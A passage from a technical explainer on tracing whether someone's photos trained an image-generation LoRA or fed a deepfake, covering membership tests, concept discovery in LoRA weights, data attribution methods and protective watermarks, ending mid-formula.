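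The reference LoRAs must be trained much like the suspected one. Flipping images horizontally during training, a common way to add variety, cut accuracy from 86 to 60 percent. If an investigator can match the training method, the estimated number of training images could help test a claim about a whole set of photos. A LoRA that appears to have been trained on 50 images can't have come from a folder of 12 alone, and one that appears to have been trained on 12 didn't use all of a 50-photo album. Investigators can also use the estimate to decide when to stop looking for more training photos, though it doesn't identify any of them.

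A LoRA's weights can also reveal whom it depicts when its maker has hidden this. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of CivitAI in which 33,804 of 221,304 model files, about 15 percent, were flagged as targeting real people. Moderators depend largely on the uploader's description, which may be false or incomplete.

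Their method, SCOPE, needs only the LoRA and its base model. It looks for a prompt that brings out whatever the LoRA was mainly trained to draw. If z is the numerical form of a word as it enters a layer, the LoRA's effect on it has the size

‖ΔW z‖² = Σ σⱼ² (vⱼ · z)²

where the vⱼ are the main input directions of ΔW and the σⱼ are their singular values. Words that line up with the strongest directions produce the largest response. SCOPE can calculate this without drawing anything, so it can try a very large number of words and combinations. It repeatedly recombines the best prompts, then generates pictures from a shortlist, with and without the LoRA. The winning prompt is one whose pictures are consistent with each other, resemble those from other good prompts, and differ from what the base model draws.

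For a LoRA of Brad Pitt, the best prompt found was mostly nonsense but included "braddepitt". Qiu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to compare pictures from the prompts they found with pictures from each LoRA's real trigger phrase. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and they counted anything up to 0.3 as a success. The average distance for real people was 0.078 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.111 with SDXL. The best competing method that also had no example pictures scored 0.396 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

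Part of this success comes from trigger words that contain the person's name. Replacing the names with meaningless strings raised the distance for real people to 0.224 and 0.204 on the two models, still within the limit. Some LoRAs were also trained in a way that spreads the signal across many directions. Of those that could still draw their subject, only 4 percent went undiscovered. CLIP is not a face-recognition network, so a moderator would need to check separately that the face is the person's.

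SCOPE looks for one main subject in each LoRA. Qiu and colleagues haven't tested it on LoRAs merged into a larger model or on models built on diffusion transformers, such as FLUX. They stress that a failed search doesn't clear a LoRA. A successful search gives investigators a person-level result, the subject's name, so they know whose photos to collect as candidates for a membership test.

### The missing baseline

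There is a more basic objection to using any of these tests as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider someone who wants to convince a third party, such as a court, that a developer used their data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A positive result is convincing only if it would be unlikely for a model that was not trained on the data.
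2. To find out how unlikely, the accuser needs to run the test on such models, which should otherwise be the same as the suspected one.
3. The accuser doesn't know what else was in the training set and can't afford to retrain a large model, so they can't produce these models.
4. The accuser therefore can't establish the test's false positive rate.

Using other photos as non-members doesn't solve the problem, because they may differ from the disputed photos in ways that affect the score. In the Danish study, the test looked useful when the non-members were AAU portraits but nearly worthless when they were DTU portraits.

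The objection is weaker for LoRAs than for the large models that Zhang, Das and colleagues had in mind, because the base model is often public and retraining takes little compute. An investigator can train 50 LoRAs on other photos of the same person, run the test on each, and see how often it wrongly flags the disputed photo. The investigator still doesn't know the rest of the real fine-tuning set, the captions or the settings. If the real set included another shot from the same session and none of the 50 did, the investigator would underestimate the false positive rate. The comparison LoRAs should therefore include some trained on the other available photos that most resemble the disputed one.

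A photographer may also already have non-members. Suppose she took 40 portraits in one session, posted 10 and kept the other 30 on a private drive, where a stranger couldn't have trained on them. She presumably posted the best ones, and may have retouched them, so those 10 might score differently in any model. She can check by running the same test on LoRAs made before she posted the photos. If the 10 already stand out there, the difference comes from how she chose or retouched them. If they stand out only in the suspected LoRA, the evidence that it was trained on them is considerably stronger, although this still doesn't give an exact error rate.

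Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest three ways to produce sound evidence that a model was trained on particular data. One uses "canaries", data planted so that its use can be detected later. A person could make 100 versions of a portrait, each with a different small random change, then post one chosen at random and keep the rest private. If nobody trained the model on the posted version, the random choice makes that version no more likely than any other to score highest on a test for training data, so the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 100. If the person does this independently with two portraits, the chance that both posted versions rank first without having been used is 1 in 10,000. The calculation holds whatever else was in the fine-tuning set. Watermarks designed for training data can rely on the same kind of random choice.

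Canaries don't help someone whose ordinary photos are already online. The remaining option that Zhang, Das and colleagues propose is data extraction, which needs no preparation. The investigator tries to make the model reproduce a training photo. Getting the right face proves little, since any LoRA of that person should produce it. But if the output also matches a particular photo's shirt creases, stray hair and half-hidden background sign, that would be very hard to explain unless that photo, or another shot from the same moment, was in the set.

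## Measuring how much each training photo shaped a picture

A photo can be in a LoRA's fine-tuning set and still have almost no effect on a particular picture. Researchers call the size of that effect influence and estimate it for each training photo using data attribution.

A photo's influence on a generated picture is easy to confuse with its membership in the training set or its resemblance to the picture. Suppose someone trains a LoRA on 12 photos of a woman, one of which shows her from behind at a distance. A generated close-up of her face would probably look much the same without that photo, even though it was in the training set. Now suppose a friend took another photo half a second after one of the 12, but it wasn't used in training. That photo had no influence on the close-up, even though it may resemble it more than any training photo does.

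### Retraining without a photo

The most direct way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining, which applies the counterfactual test to a single training photo. The investigator removes photo i from the fine-tuning set D, trains again with the same settings, and calculates

Δᵢ = L(picture, model trained without i) − L(picture, model trained on D)

L is the same noise-prediction error that membership tests use, measured here on the generated picture. If L is higher for the model without photo i, that model represents the picture less well. The investigator can also have both models generate the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise, and measure how much the results differ.

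The redrawing test needs a fixed seed, since a new seed would change the picture even if the model stayed the same. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed a random 40 percent of the training images, retrained the diffusion model from scratch, and got strikingly similar pictures from the same seeds. So if removing a small, deliberately chosen group changes a picture a lot, the images in that group probably mattered.

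That stability comes from models trained on tens of thousands of varied images. A LoRA trained on 12 photos may be less stable, and its training also has random elements, such as the order of the photos. An investigator should therefore retrain on the full set several times to see how much the picture varies by chance.

Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for a large model. The MS COCO photo collection, for example, has 118,287 training images, so leaving out each one in turn would take 118,287 retrainings, and testing pairs of images would take even more. Researchers have instead looked for shortcuts, which they check with a limited amount of retraining.

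### Pictures with a known influence

An attribution method is hard to judge without knowing which training images influenced a picture. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created known influences by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on one photo of an object or a handful of artworks in one style. They then generated pictures of that object or in that style, so the added images, which they call exemplars, must have influenced the results. Each fine-tuning run took about six minutes, and they made more than 18,000 models and 4 million pictures this way.

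They then mixed the exemplars with a million random images from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and tested whether existing image-recognition networks could find them. Each network ranked the images by their similarity to the generated picture. Depending on the network, 19 to 55 percent of the object exemplars and 17 to 23 percent of the style exemplars ranked in the top ten, compared with about 0.001 percent by chance.

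To improve on this, Wang and colleagues trained a small extra layer that pulls each generated picture's embedding towards its own exemplar and pushes it away from other exemplars. They avoided using LAION images as the wrong answers in training, because the layer might have just learned to tell one collection from another. The layer usually helped, even with kinds of objects and artworks it had not seen.

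The finished tool never examines the model, so it would give the same ranking whichever program had made the picture. It measures how closely each photo resembles the picture, and was tuned on examples of training photos influencing pictures. The test was also much easier than tracing a picture of a person, because a random LAION image is far easier to rule out than another portrait of the same woman. Results on this benchmark were a less reliable guide to performance when the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 unrelated photos instead of a few related ones.

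### Unlearning the picture

A method that does examine the model came a year later, from Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. Making a model forget each training image in turn would take far too long, so they reversed the process. They make the model forget the generated picture, then look for the training images that it has partly forgotten as well:

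1. Measure the model's error on every training image.
2. Change the weights θ to increase the error on the generated picture.
3. Measure the error on every training image again.
4. Rank the training images by how much their error rose.

Step 2 needs care, because a model pushed hard to forget one picture will forget nearly everything else too. The update is

θ ← θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(picture, θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error on the picture rises fastest, α sets the step size and N is the number of training images. F, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's performance on the rest of the training data depends on each weight, so multiplying by F⁻¹ makes important weights move less. Wang and colleagues changed only the weights that connect words to parts of the picture, which worked better than changing all of them.

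To check the rankings, researchers took 110 pictures generated by a model trained on MS COCO. For each picture and method, they removed the highest-ranked training images and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the 500 images that unlearning ranked highest, about 0.4 percent of the collection, raised the error on the generated picture by 0.0056. Removing either 500 or 4,000 random images raised it by 0.0035. Because the number of random images made no difference, that 0.0035 seems to come from retraining itself, which leaves 0.0021 as the effect of the chosen images.

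The training images that matched the generated picture most closely pixel by pixel had almost no special influence on it. Removing 500 of them raised the error by 0.0036, barely more than removing random images did.

The method can also work on part of a picture. Wang and colleagues took a picture with a motorcycle and a stop sign, unlearned each object separately, and got different training images for each. An investigator could do the same with a face, so that the background doesn't affect the ranking.

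The method was also tested on 20 of the fine-tuned models from the 2023 benchmark, which is closer to the LoRA case. It found object exemplars about as well as the tuned resemblance tool and style exemplars much better, but the wrong answers were again random LAION images. The retraining experiment doesn't show whether the method ranks single photos correctly either, because it removed at least 500 images at a time.

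### From hours to milliseconds

Unlearning took 2.28 hours per picture on MS COCO, mostly because the program has to measure the error on every training image. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a much faster system to imitate the rankings that unlearning produces.

The researchers generated 5,000 pictures and, for each one, picked out the 10,000 training images that looked most similar. They ranked these candidates using an improved version of the unlearning method, with a better estimate of F. They then trained a small network on features of the images and their captions, so that the cosine similarity between two embeddings predicts the rank. The system computes the training images' embeddings once and stores them. To attribute a new picture, it computes that picture's embedding and searches for the closest matches.

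A search takes 18.7 milliseconds, which is about 440,000 times faster than unlearning and 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK, an earlier method by other researchers. D-TRAK compares the direction each training image pushes the model's weights with the direction the generated picture would push them. The table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues removed the images each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Higher numbers mean the removed images mattered more.

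| How the removed images were chosen | Time per picture | Rise in error (× 0.001), 500 removed | Rise in error, 4,000 removed | Change in redrawn picture (× 0.01), 500 removed | Change in redrawn picture, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Image and caption similarity, untuned | 19 ms | 4.9 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Fast system | 19 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
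| D-TRAK | 47 s | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning, 2024 version | 2.28 h | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Unlearning, improved version | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

The fast system keeps most of the accuracy of unlearning when judged by the model's error, but it is only slightly better than ordinary similarity when judged by the redrawn picture, which matters more for tracing. With 500 images removed, the difference between 4.8 and 4.6 is within the margin of error.

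Wang and colleagues also built a version for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they could only check whether it predicted the slow method's rankings, because retraining Stable Diffusion repeatedly would cost too much. This version needed captions to predict the rankings well, which would be a problem for a LoRA of one person if the training photos' captions are all alike.

The fast system inherits any mistakes in the rankings it learned from. It predicts only ranks, so an investigator can't use it to learn whether the top photo mattered enormously or was just slightly ahead of the other 11. The system also needs a lot of preparation before it can run quickly, which is worthwhile for a company that attributes millions of pictures but probably not for a dispute about one.

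### Later tests and newer methods

When Serrà and colleagues re-implemented the 2024 unlearning method, it did little better than chance at finding the training images that most influenced a picture. They generated 20 pictures, removed the 2 percent of training images the method ranked highest for each, retrained the model once without any of those images, and regenerated the pictures from the same seeds. They compared how the pictures changed with how they changed after random images were removed. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did no better than random choice. It scored 0.55 on CIFAR-10 (tiny photos of animals and vehicles), 0.51 on ArtBench (paintings) and 0.53 on MS COCO.

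Their own method, MUCS, scored 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76. It also unlearns the generated picture, but keeps training on the ordinary images at the same time and stops once the model's error on the picture is close to that of an untrained network. Its score for a training image is the average of

(L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are the errors on that image before and after unlearning. Dividing by the sum prevents images with unusually large errors from dominating. MUCS also uses the same noise samples for every measurement, and without this its AUC on MS COCO fell by 19 percent.

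It isn't clear why the older method did so much worse here than in its developers' own test. Serrà and colleagues used different models and smaller pictures, and tuned the older method's settings only on CIFAR-10. They suggest these settings are hard to get right. A method this sensitive to its settings would be difficult to defend in court, especially if the opposing expert could choose other reasonable ones and get a different ranking.

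*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a slow method, TID, and a fast imitation of it, TIDE. On MS COCO, TID scored 0.78, TIDE 0.75 and MUCS 0.74. Similarity according to DINO, a general image-recognition network, scored 0.73, so resemblance was nearly as good a guide to influence as MUCS on that collection. On the paintings, DINO similarity scored only 0.57, against 0.89 for TID. TIDE takes milliseconds per picture, but each version works only for the model and training set it learned from, so every new LoRA would need its own version.

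Another recent approach traces one aspect of a picture at a time. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activity under two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the object or the style, and follow the difference through the denoising steps. They trained a small model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles, which were not in its training data. The top-ranked training image had the right shape in 91 percent of tests for shape and the right colour in 91 percent of tests for colour. This shows that the method can separate shape from colour, but not that the top-ranked image influenced the picture more than other images with the same shape or colour.

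### Faces, LoRAs and groups of photos

Nobody appears to have published a retraining test of these methods on a LoRA of one person. The closest work is *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which studied a model trained on photos of 50 celebrities and a LoRA trained on paintings by 258 artists. The researchers treated all the images from one celebrity or artist as a unit, and measured a property of each model as a whole: the demographic diversity of the celebrity model's faces and the aesthetic quality of the LoRA's best paintings.

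To divide the credit, they used the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Imagine adding the contributors to the training set one at a time, in some order, and recording how much each one changes the result when added. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the group of contributors added before i, and v is the result after training on a group. Since exact calculation would require a model for every possible group, Lin and colleagues sampled groups and sped up the retraining by removing less important weights.

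They then predicted how 100 models, each trained on a random half of the contributors, would rank. For the celebrity faces, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.26 with Shapley values and −0.01 with leave-one-out scores. For the LoRA, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.04, respectively. Leaving out one contributor at a time gave almost no useful information. The Shapley values did better, but their result for faces was weak, and it concerns the diversity of the model's output, not the origin of one picture.

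Adding up single-image scores often underestimates a group's influence, according to earlier findings cited in *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026). *SurrogateSHAP* estimates Shapley values without retraining, using the existing model's pictures for a contributor's prompts in place of those a retrained model would produce. This requires prompts that identify each contributor, such as artists' names, which aren't available when photos of one person all share a trigger word.

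### A LoRA trained on 12 photos

With a small LoRA, an investigator can do the retraining instead of using shortcuts. *DiffLoRA* (2024) lists 1,052 seconds as the time to train a LoRA of one person with DreamBooth. At that rate, 12 retrainings would take about three and a half hours.

Suppose the investigator has the 12 photos, their captions and the training settings, along with the prompt and seed of a generated picture. The picture shows a woman with short hair and glasses. Photos 1 to 3 are a burst taken just after a haircut, and she has long hair in the other nine. Only photo 4 shows her with glasses. The investigator retrains the LoRA without various photos, redraws the picture each time, and measures how far it is from the original. (The numbers are invented.)

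| Photos left out | Difference from the original picture |
|---|---|
| None, retrained several times | 2.0 on average |
| Photo 1 | 2.2 |
| Photo 2 | 2.1 |
| Photo 3 | 2.3 |
| Photo 4 | 5.1 |
| Any one of photos 5 to 12 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| Photos 1, 2 and 3 together | 9.0 |
| Any three of photos 5 to 12 | 2.4 to 3.0 |

Photo 4 clearly mattered, since the glasses disappear without it. Photos 1 to 3 look irrelevant when the investigator removes them one at a time, because the model still learns about the short hair from the other two. Removing all three has the largest effect in the table. Near-duplicates hide one another's influence in this way, so a photographer who took the burst could wrongly conclude from the leave-one-out results that none of those photos mattered.

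The Shapley value handles this better. Removing the whole burst adds 7.0 to the usual difference of 2.0. If any one of the three photos is enough to teach the model about the hair, the first one in an ordering gets the full 7.0 and the other two get nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orderings, so each gets about 2.3. Photo 4 gets 3.1, assuming its effect adds to theirs. That makes it the most influential single photo, although the burst as a whole mattered more than twice as much.

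Testing every subset of a 12-photo training set would take 4,096 training runs, or about 50 days at the *DiffLoRA* rate. It makes more sense to group the photos by occasion, clothing or hairstyle and leave out one group at a time. Resemblance is useful for forming the groups, even though it doesn't measure influence. The investigator should choose the groups before seeing any results, because if hundreds of groups are tested, a few will probably show a large effect by chance.

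Removing three photos without changing the number of training steps also makes the program repeat each of the nine remaining photos a third more often. This could alter the picture regardless of which three are missing, so the table includes a comparison with removing three other photos.

If the seed is unknown, the investigator can't redraw the picture but can still compare the models' errors on it, averaged over many samples of noise. A judge would find this comparison less intuitive than seeing the glasses disappear.

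### Where attribution is practical

All the methods that measure influence rather than resemblance need the model and its training images. As Lin and colleagues note, people outside the company that runs a model may not have either. Someone who finds a fake picture of herself on an anonymous account usually doesn't know which LoRA made it. She can compare the picture with her own photos, but that measures only resemblance.

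An internal audit is a much better fit. A company that trains LoRAs for its customers already has the photos, settings and seeds, and can do the retraining. A court could also order a defendant to hand over the LoRA file and the fine-tuning set. Nobody would then need a statistical test to find out which photos were in the set, and the remaining dispute would be about how much they influenced a particular picture.

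Retraining can also help check that the defendant handed over everything. Suppose the questioned picture shows the woman with short hair, which the prompt didn't specify, but a LoRA trained on the disclosed photos with the disclosed settings and seeds always draws her with long hair. Some photos may be missing. A different software version or an undisclosed setting could also explain the mismatch, so the investigator would need to rule those out first.

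Even with full access, a high score indicates only that a photo influenced the picture. Liu and colleagues warn that "attribution scores alone do not establish copying" or a right to compensation. A photo may have a large influence because it is the only one in which the person wears glasses, while the face in the picture comes mostly from the other 11.

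## Watermarks placed in photos before they are used

People can hide a watermark in their photos before posting them. If the watermark later appears in a generated picture, they can link the picture to their photos without needing access to the model or a set of candidate photos to compare. Whether the watermark appears depends on what the image generator takes from a photo.

Most recent hidden watermarks rely on two neural networks. An encoder changes the photo's pixels slightly to store a message, a string of bits (zeros and ones), and a decoder reads the message back. Researchers train the two together and damage the marked photos before passing them to the decoder, for instance by compressing or blurring them, so that the encoder learns to store the message in a form that survives. The payload is the number of bits in the message, and the bit error rate is the share of them that the decoder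 gets wrong. Random guessing would get about half the bits wrong, so a rate of 50 percent means that the message is lost.

### Why a mark in an identity photo usually disappears

A face swapper like InSwapper uses the identity photo only to compute an embedding with a face-recognition network. Researchers train these networks to give similar embeddings for photos of the same person, whether the photos are sharp or blurry, bright or dark. A watermark's faint pixel pattern is the kind of difference the networks learn to ignore. None of the identity photo's pixels reach the generated picture, so the decoder has no watermark to detect.

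To survive, the mark would have to change the embedding enough to show in the new face. This may be possible. Suppose a marked photo's embedding has a similarity of 0.99 to that of the unmarked version. Because embeddings have length 1, the mark has shifted it by √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 0.14. Xu and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.521 between ordinary photos of the same person, which corresponds to a distance of 0.98. But if those natural differences were spread evenly over all 512 directions, they would typically amount to only 0.98/√512, or about 0.04, along the direction of the mark. A detector given that direction could then pick out the shift.

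In practice, the differences between photos probably concentrate in certain directions, such as those for pose and expression. The swapper would also have to carry the shift into the new face, and leftover features of the base face would interfere with it. The face-swap watermarks described below don't attempt this.

Reference-image generators often take in more of the photo, but they still redraw it, so a faint pattern is unlikely to survive. Visible content is more likely to survive, since some of these generators copy jackets and haircuts. A watermark for these generators therefore needs to be something they will draw.

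A LoRA learns mainly what its training photos have in common. Unrelated marks on different photos tend to cancel out, so the owner has to make a consistent change to many photos, in a form that the model learns easily. Ordinary watermarks can fail to carry over to the LoRA's pictures. *HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested one called Recipe on pictures of faces. A detector distinguished marked from unmarked photos with 99.3 percent accuracy, but on pictures from a LoRA trained on the marked photos, the detector's accuracy was 50.6 percent, about the same as guessing. The hidden logo in the Danish study didn't help either.

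### Marks that survive a face swap

A mark in the base photo survives much more easily, because a swap keeps most of that photo. *All in One* (Wu, Wang and Guo, 2026) describes LIDMark, which stores 152 values in a photo. Sixteen are bits of an identifying code, and the other 136 are the horizontal and vertical positions of 68 facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes. After a suspected swap, a program reads the stored landmarks and compares them with the ones it finds in the picture. If they are more than about 3.2 pixels apart on average, it reports a manipulation. It can also compare the eyes, nose and mouth separately to find which part changed. This check had an AUC of 0.94.

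Wu and colleagues put face-editing tools between the encoder and the decoder during training. Each swap put a face from another photo onto the watermarked photo. On images 256 pixels wide, the bit error rate for the 16-bit code was 0.97 percent after a swap with SimSwap, 2.44 percent with UniFace, 0.01 percent with CSCS and 0.84 percent with InfoSwap. They had left InfoSwap out of training to test the watermark against a new face-swapping tool.

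The bit error rate was much higher, at 8.47 percent, for StarGAN-v2, which changes attributes such as hair colour across the whole picture. This fits the idea that the code survives face swaps partly because they leave the background unchanged. The average over all five tools was 2.55 percent at this size and 3.33 percent at 128 pixels. Some older watermarks did far worse, such as EditGuard, whose bit error rate after SimSwap was 45 to 48 percent, close to the rate from random guessing.

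Even a low bit error rate can corrupt a code. If errors were independent, a rate of 2.55 percent would leave all 16 bits correct in only 66 percent of pictures, and a single wrong bit turns one photo's code into another's. Sixteen bits also allow only 65,536 codes. Wu and colleagues derive each code from the photo's file name with a hash function, which in effect picks one at random, so in a collection of about 300 photos, two will more likely than not share a code. A 32-bit version allows about 4.3 billion codes, but its average bit error rate was 3.26 percent.

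*WaveGuard* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2025) stores a longer message, with 30 bits in a photo 128 pixels wide and 128 bits in one 256 pixels wide. It splits one of the photo's colour channels into wavelets, which separate fine detail by direction, and puts the message into two of the six directions. Some of the message spills over into two others, which gives the decoder more signal to read. After face swaps with SimSwap, the bit error rates were 0.16 percent at the smaller size and 0.01 percent at the larger one. At those rates, again assuming independent errors, the whole message would survive in about 95 percent of the smaller pictures and 99 percent of the larger ones. *WaveGuard* appears to have been trained and tested on the same pool of editing tools, so a new face-swapping tool could cause more errors.

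WaveGuard has a second decoder that reads the code after ordinary compression or blurring but fails after a face swap, getting about 45 to 47 percent of the bits wrong. If one decoder finds a code and the other doesn't, someone has probably altered the face.

Both systems identify the base photo. Suppose Anna's holiday photo and Ben's portrait both carry marks, and someone puts Ben's face on Anna's body. The decoder should return Anna's code, and concluding that her photo supplied the face would be a serious mistake. Ben's mark is probably gone. Anna's code could still help Ben, because it leads to the original base photo, which an investigator needs to re-create the swap with each of Ben's portraits.

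Das, Adak and colleagues (2026), in *SAiW*, instead watermark finished pictures, both genuine photos and fakes, to record where each one came from. The mark is a black-and-white logo of 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096 bits, and each logo stands for one source, such as FaceApp or InsightFace's swapper. The decoder recovered about 96 to 99 percent of the bits after JPEG compression, blurring or Instagram-style filters. These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because a decoder that always returned an all-white square would score 90 percent on a logo that is nine-tenths white.

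SAiW also includes a classifier that identifies the source directly. It was right 84.06 percent of the time when distinguishing among six tools, marked genuine photos and unmarked pictures. That is surprisingly low, because if the decoder recovers a logo almost perfectly, comparing it with the known logos should identify the source nearly every time. In any case, a logo on a fake is evidence about the tool, and like other marks that a generating service puts on its outputs, it is there only if whoever runs the tool adds it. Das and colleagues didn't test whether a mark in a genuine photo survives a later face swap.

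| System | Where the mark goes | Payload | Bit error rate after SimSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDMark | Base photo | 16-bit code and 136 landmark values | 0.02% at 128 pixels, 0.97% at 256 |
| WaveGuard | Base photo | 30 bits at 128 pixels, 128 bits at 256 | 0.16% at 128 pixels, 0.01% at 256 |
| SAiW | Finished picture | Logo of 4,096 bits | Not tested |

### Planted images in reference databases

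Some image services keep a database of reference images. When a user enters a prompt, the service retrieves suitable images from the database and passes them to the generator. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An agency with thousands of portraits might suspect that such a database includes its collection.

ImageSentinel, a system from 2025, lets the owner of a photo collection check whether an image-generation service holds it. Before releasing the collection, the owner adds some synthetic pictures, called sentinels, that fit in with the rest. Each sentinel has its own random string of characters, which works as a search key. The owner later enters the string as a prompt. A service that holds the collection should retrieve the sentinel and generate something that resembles it, while other services should not. The test still works if the generator destroys every faint pattern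 in the sentinel, because the evidence is in the visible content.

The owner could also choose at random what to plant, as with canaries, which makes the false positive rate easy to calculate. Suppose the owner makes two versions of each of 20 sentinels and tosses a coin for each sentinel to decide which version to plant. If the service never had the collection, the chance that all 20 outputs are closer to the planted version is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

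A positive result shows that the service holds the collection, or at least the sentinels, but not that a particular portrait contributed to a particular picture. Sentinels also don't help someone whose portrait a user uploads directly, because the service doesn't search a database for the portrait.

### Watermarks that a model learns

*DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bends photos very slightly to mark them in case they are used for fine-tuning. The program chooses random shifts at the points of a coarse grid, smooths them over the whole picture and moves the pixels accordingly. It uses the same pattern of shifts for every photo, so a model trained on the marked photos tends to generate pictures with the same slight distortion.

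The owner trains a classifier to distinguish bent photos from the originals. To test a suspected model, the owner generates N pictures with it and calculates α, the share that the classifier flags as bent. The test counts the model as trained on the photos if

√(N − 1) · (α − β − 0.05) > t · √(α(1 − α))

Here β is the share of unmarked photos that the classifier wrongly flags, 0.05 is a safety margin, and t is the cut-off for a 5 percent significance level, about 1.68 for 50 pictures. With 50 pictures and a β of zero, α must be above 13.1 percent, which means the classifier must flag at least seven of the pictures as bent.

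For the test on faces, Wang and colleagues trained LoRAs for Stable Diffusion on 1,000 celebrity photos. They identified all 20 models trained on marked photos and wrongly flagged none of the 20 others. They got the same result with five photos of a dog, which is closer to the number typically used to train a LoRA of one person. Across all nine of their fine-tuning tests, they flagged none of the 180 models that weren't trained on marked photos. However, these models differed mainly in their random seeds within each test. A LoRA trained on wide-angle selfies, where the lens distorts the face, would be a harder test for a classifier that looks for bending.

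The method works much less well if only some of the training photos are marked. Wang and colleagues measured this on a set of 833 Pokémon pictures. They also tried a version in which the owner begins the marked pictures' captions with a trigger word, "tq", and later uses that word in the test prompts.

| Share of training pictures marked | Generated pictures flagged, no trigger word | Generated pictures flagged, with trigger word |
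|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | – |

Without the trigger word, the owner must have marked about a fifth of the training set, and even then the result only just passes the threshold. The trigger word solves this problem only if the person training the model keeps the owner's captions. Someone making a LoRA of a person will usually write new captions, so a victim can't rely on the trigger word.

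### Making the mark easy to learn

A model may also learn a face well before it learns a mark. If its maker stops training once the likeness is good enough, the mark may hardly appear in the pictures. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *FT-SHIELD*, try to prevent this by designing marks that the model will learn early. For photos x₁ to x_N, they look for changes δ₁ to δ_N that solve

minimise over θ and δ: Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, c), with every value in δᵢ between −η and η

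L is the usual error in predicting noise during fine-tuning, θ stands for the weights of the model's main network, and c is a simple caption such as "a photo of person". The limit η keeps the mark hard to see. When η is 4/255, for instance, no colour value changes by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The program alternates between training the model on the marked photos and adjusting the marks to reduce the model's error further. The resulting marks fit what the model has already learned, so it learns them quickly.

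This made a large difference when Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Monet's paintings. After only 10 training steps, their detector found the mark in 56 percent of generated pictures, compared with 3.5 percent for DIAGNOSIS. After 300 steps, the figures were 97 and 55 percent. The model had fully learned the style by about 500 steps.

The detector judges one picture at a time, so it can help someone who has found a suspicious picture but not the model behind it. Different fine-tuning methods leave the mark in different forms, so Cui and colleagues trained a separate classifier E for each method. Another network, G, estimates which method produced the picture x and weights the classifiers accordingly:

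D(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

The weights wᵢ come from G and add up to 1.

Their test on faces was very small, with only three celebrities and five photos of each, and they averaged the results with those for two objects. When they knew the model had been fine-tuned with DreamBooth, they detected 98.93 percent of pictures from models trained on marked photos and wrongly flagged 1.23 percent of the others. The combined detector, which doesn't require knowing the fine-tuning method, did about as well, detecting 99.33 percent and wrongly flagging 1.08 percent. They left LoRA out of this test because its results for specific people and objects weren't satisfactory, although it did well in their tests with art styles.

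DIAGNOSIS detected only 76 percent of the DreamBooth pictures in the same comparison, with 1.2 percent false positives. That makes it weaker for judging a single picture, but 76 percent is still far above the 13 percent needed to judge a whole model. The result for textual inversion, another fine-tuning method, is more worrying because DIAGNOSIS wrongly flagged 22 percent of pictures, which could be enough to implicate a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked photos.

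SIREN, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, addresses the same weakness. It optimises the mark so that the model learns it as a feature of the subject, which makes the model more likely to reproduce it. Like DIAGNOSIS, SIREN then applies a statistical test to the suspected model's pictures.

Trainable watermarks avoid a problem that undermined the membership tests. The owner has each photo with and without the mark, so researchers can train one model on the marked photos and another on the unmarked ones, then compare the pictures the models generate. Both sets show the same people, rooms and lighting, so any consistent difference should come from the mark. Finding the mark in a questioned picture can also support both parts of a set-level claim, because it links the picture itself, as well as a model, to the marked photos. The owner would first have to rule out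 simpler explanations, such as a face swap that used one of the marked photos as its base.

### Marks that carry an owner's code

DIAGNOSIS, FT-Shield and SIREN each test whether one owner's photos were used. If thousands of people used the same method, each would need their own detector, and researchers would have to check that one owner's detector doesn't respond to another's marks. Such false matches could be a problem for FT-Shield, because every owner's marks are designed to be easy for the same model to learn, which might make them similar.

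HMARK stores a code that can identify the owner. It passes each photo through a diffusion model and, at the last denoising step, changes the values h at the network's narrowest layer:

h′ = h + Δ(s)

Here s is the owner's code, and a trained encoder converts it to the change Δ. Values at this layer affect what the picture shows more than its fine texture, so the mark may make a person look slightly older or alter their makeup a little. The effect on the pixels is roughly

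x′ ≈ x + B(x) · Δ(s)

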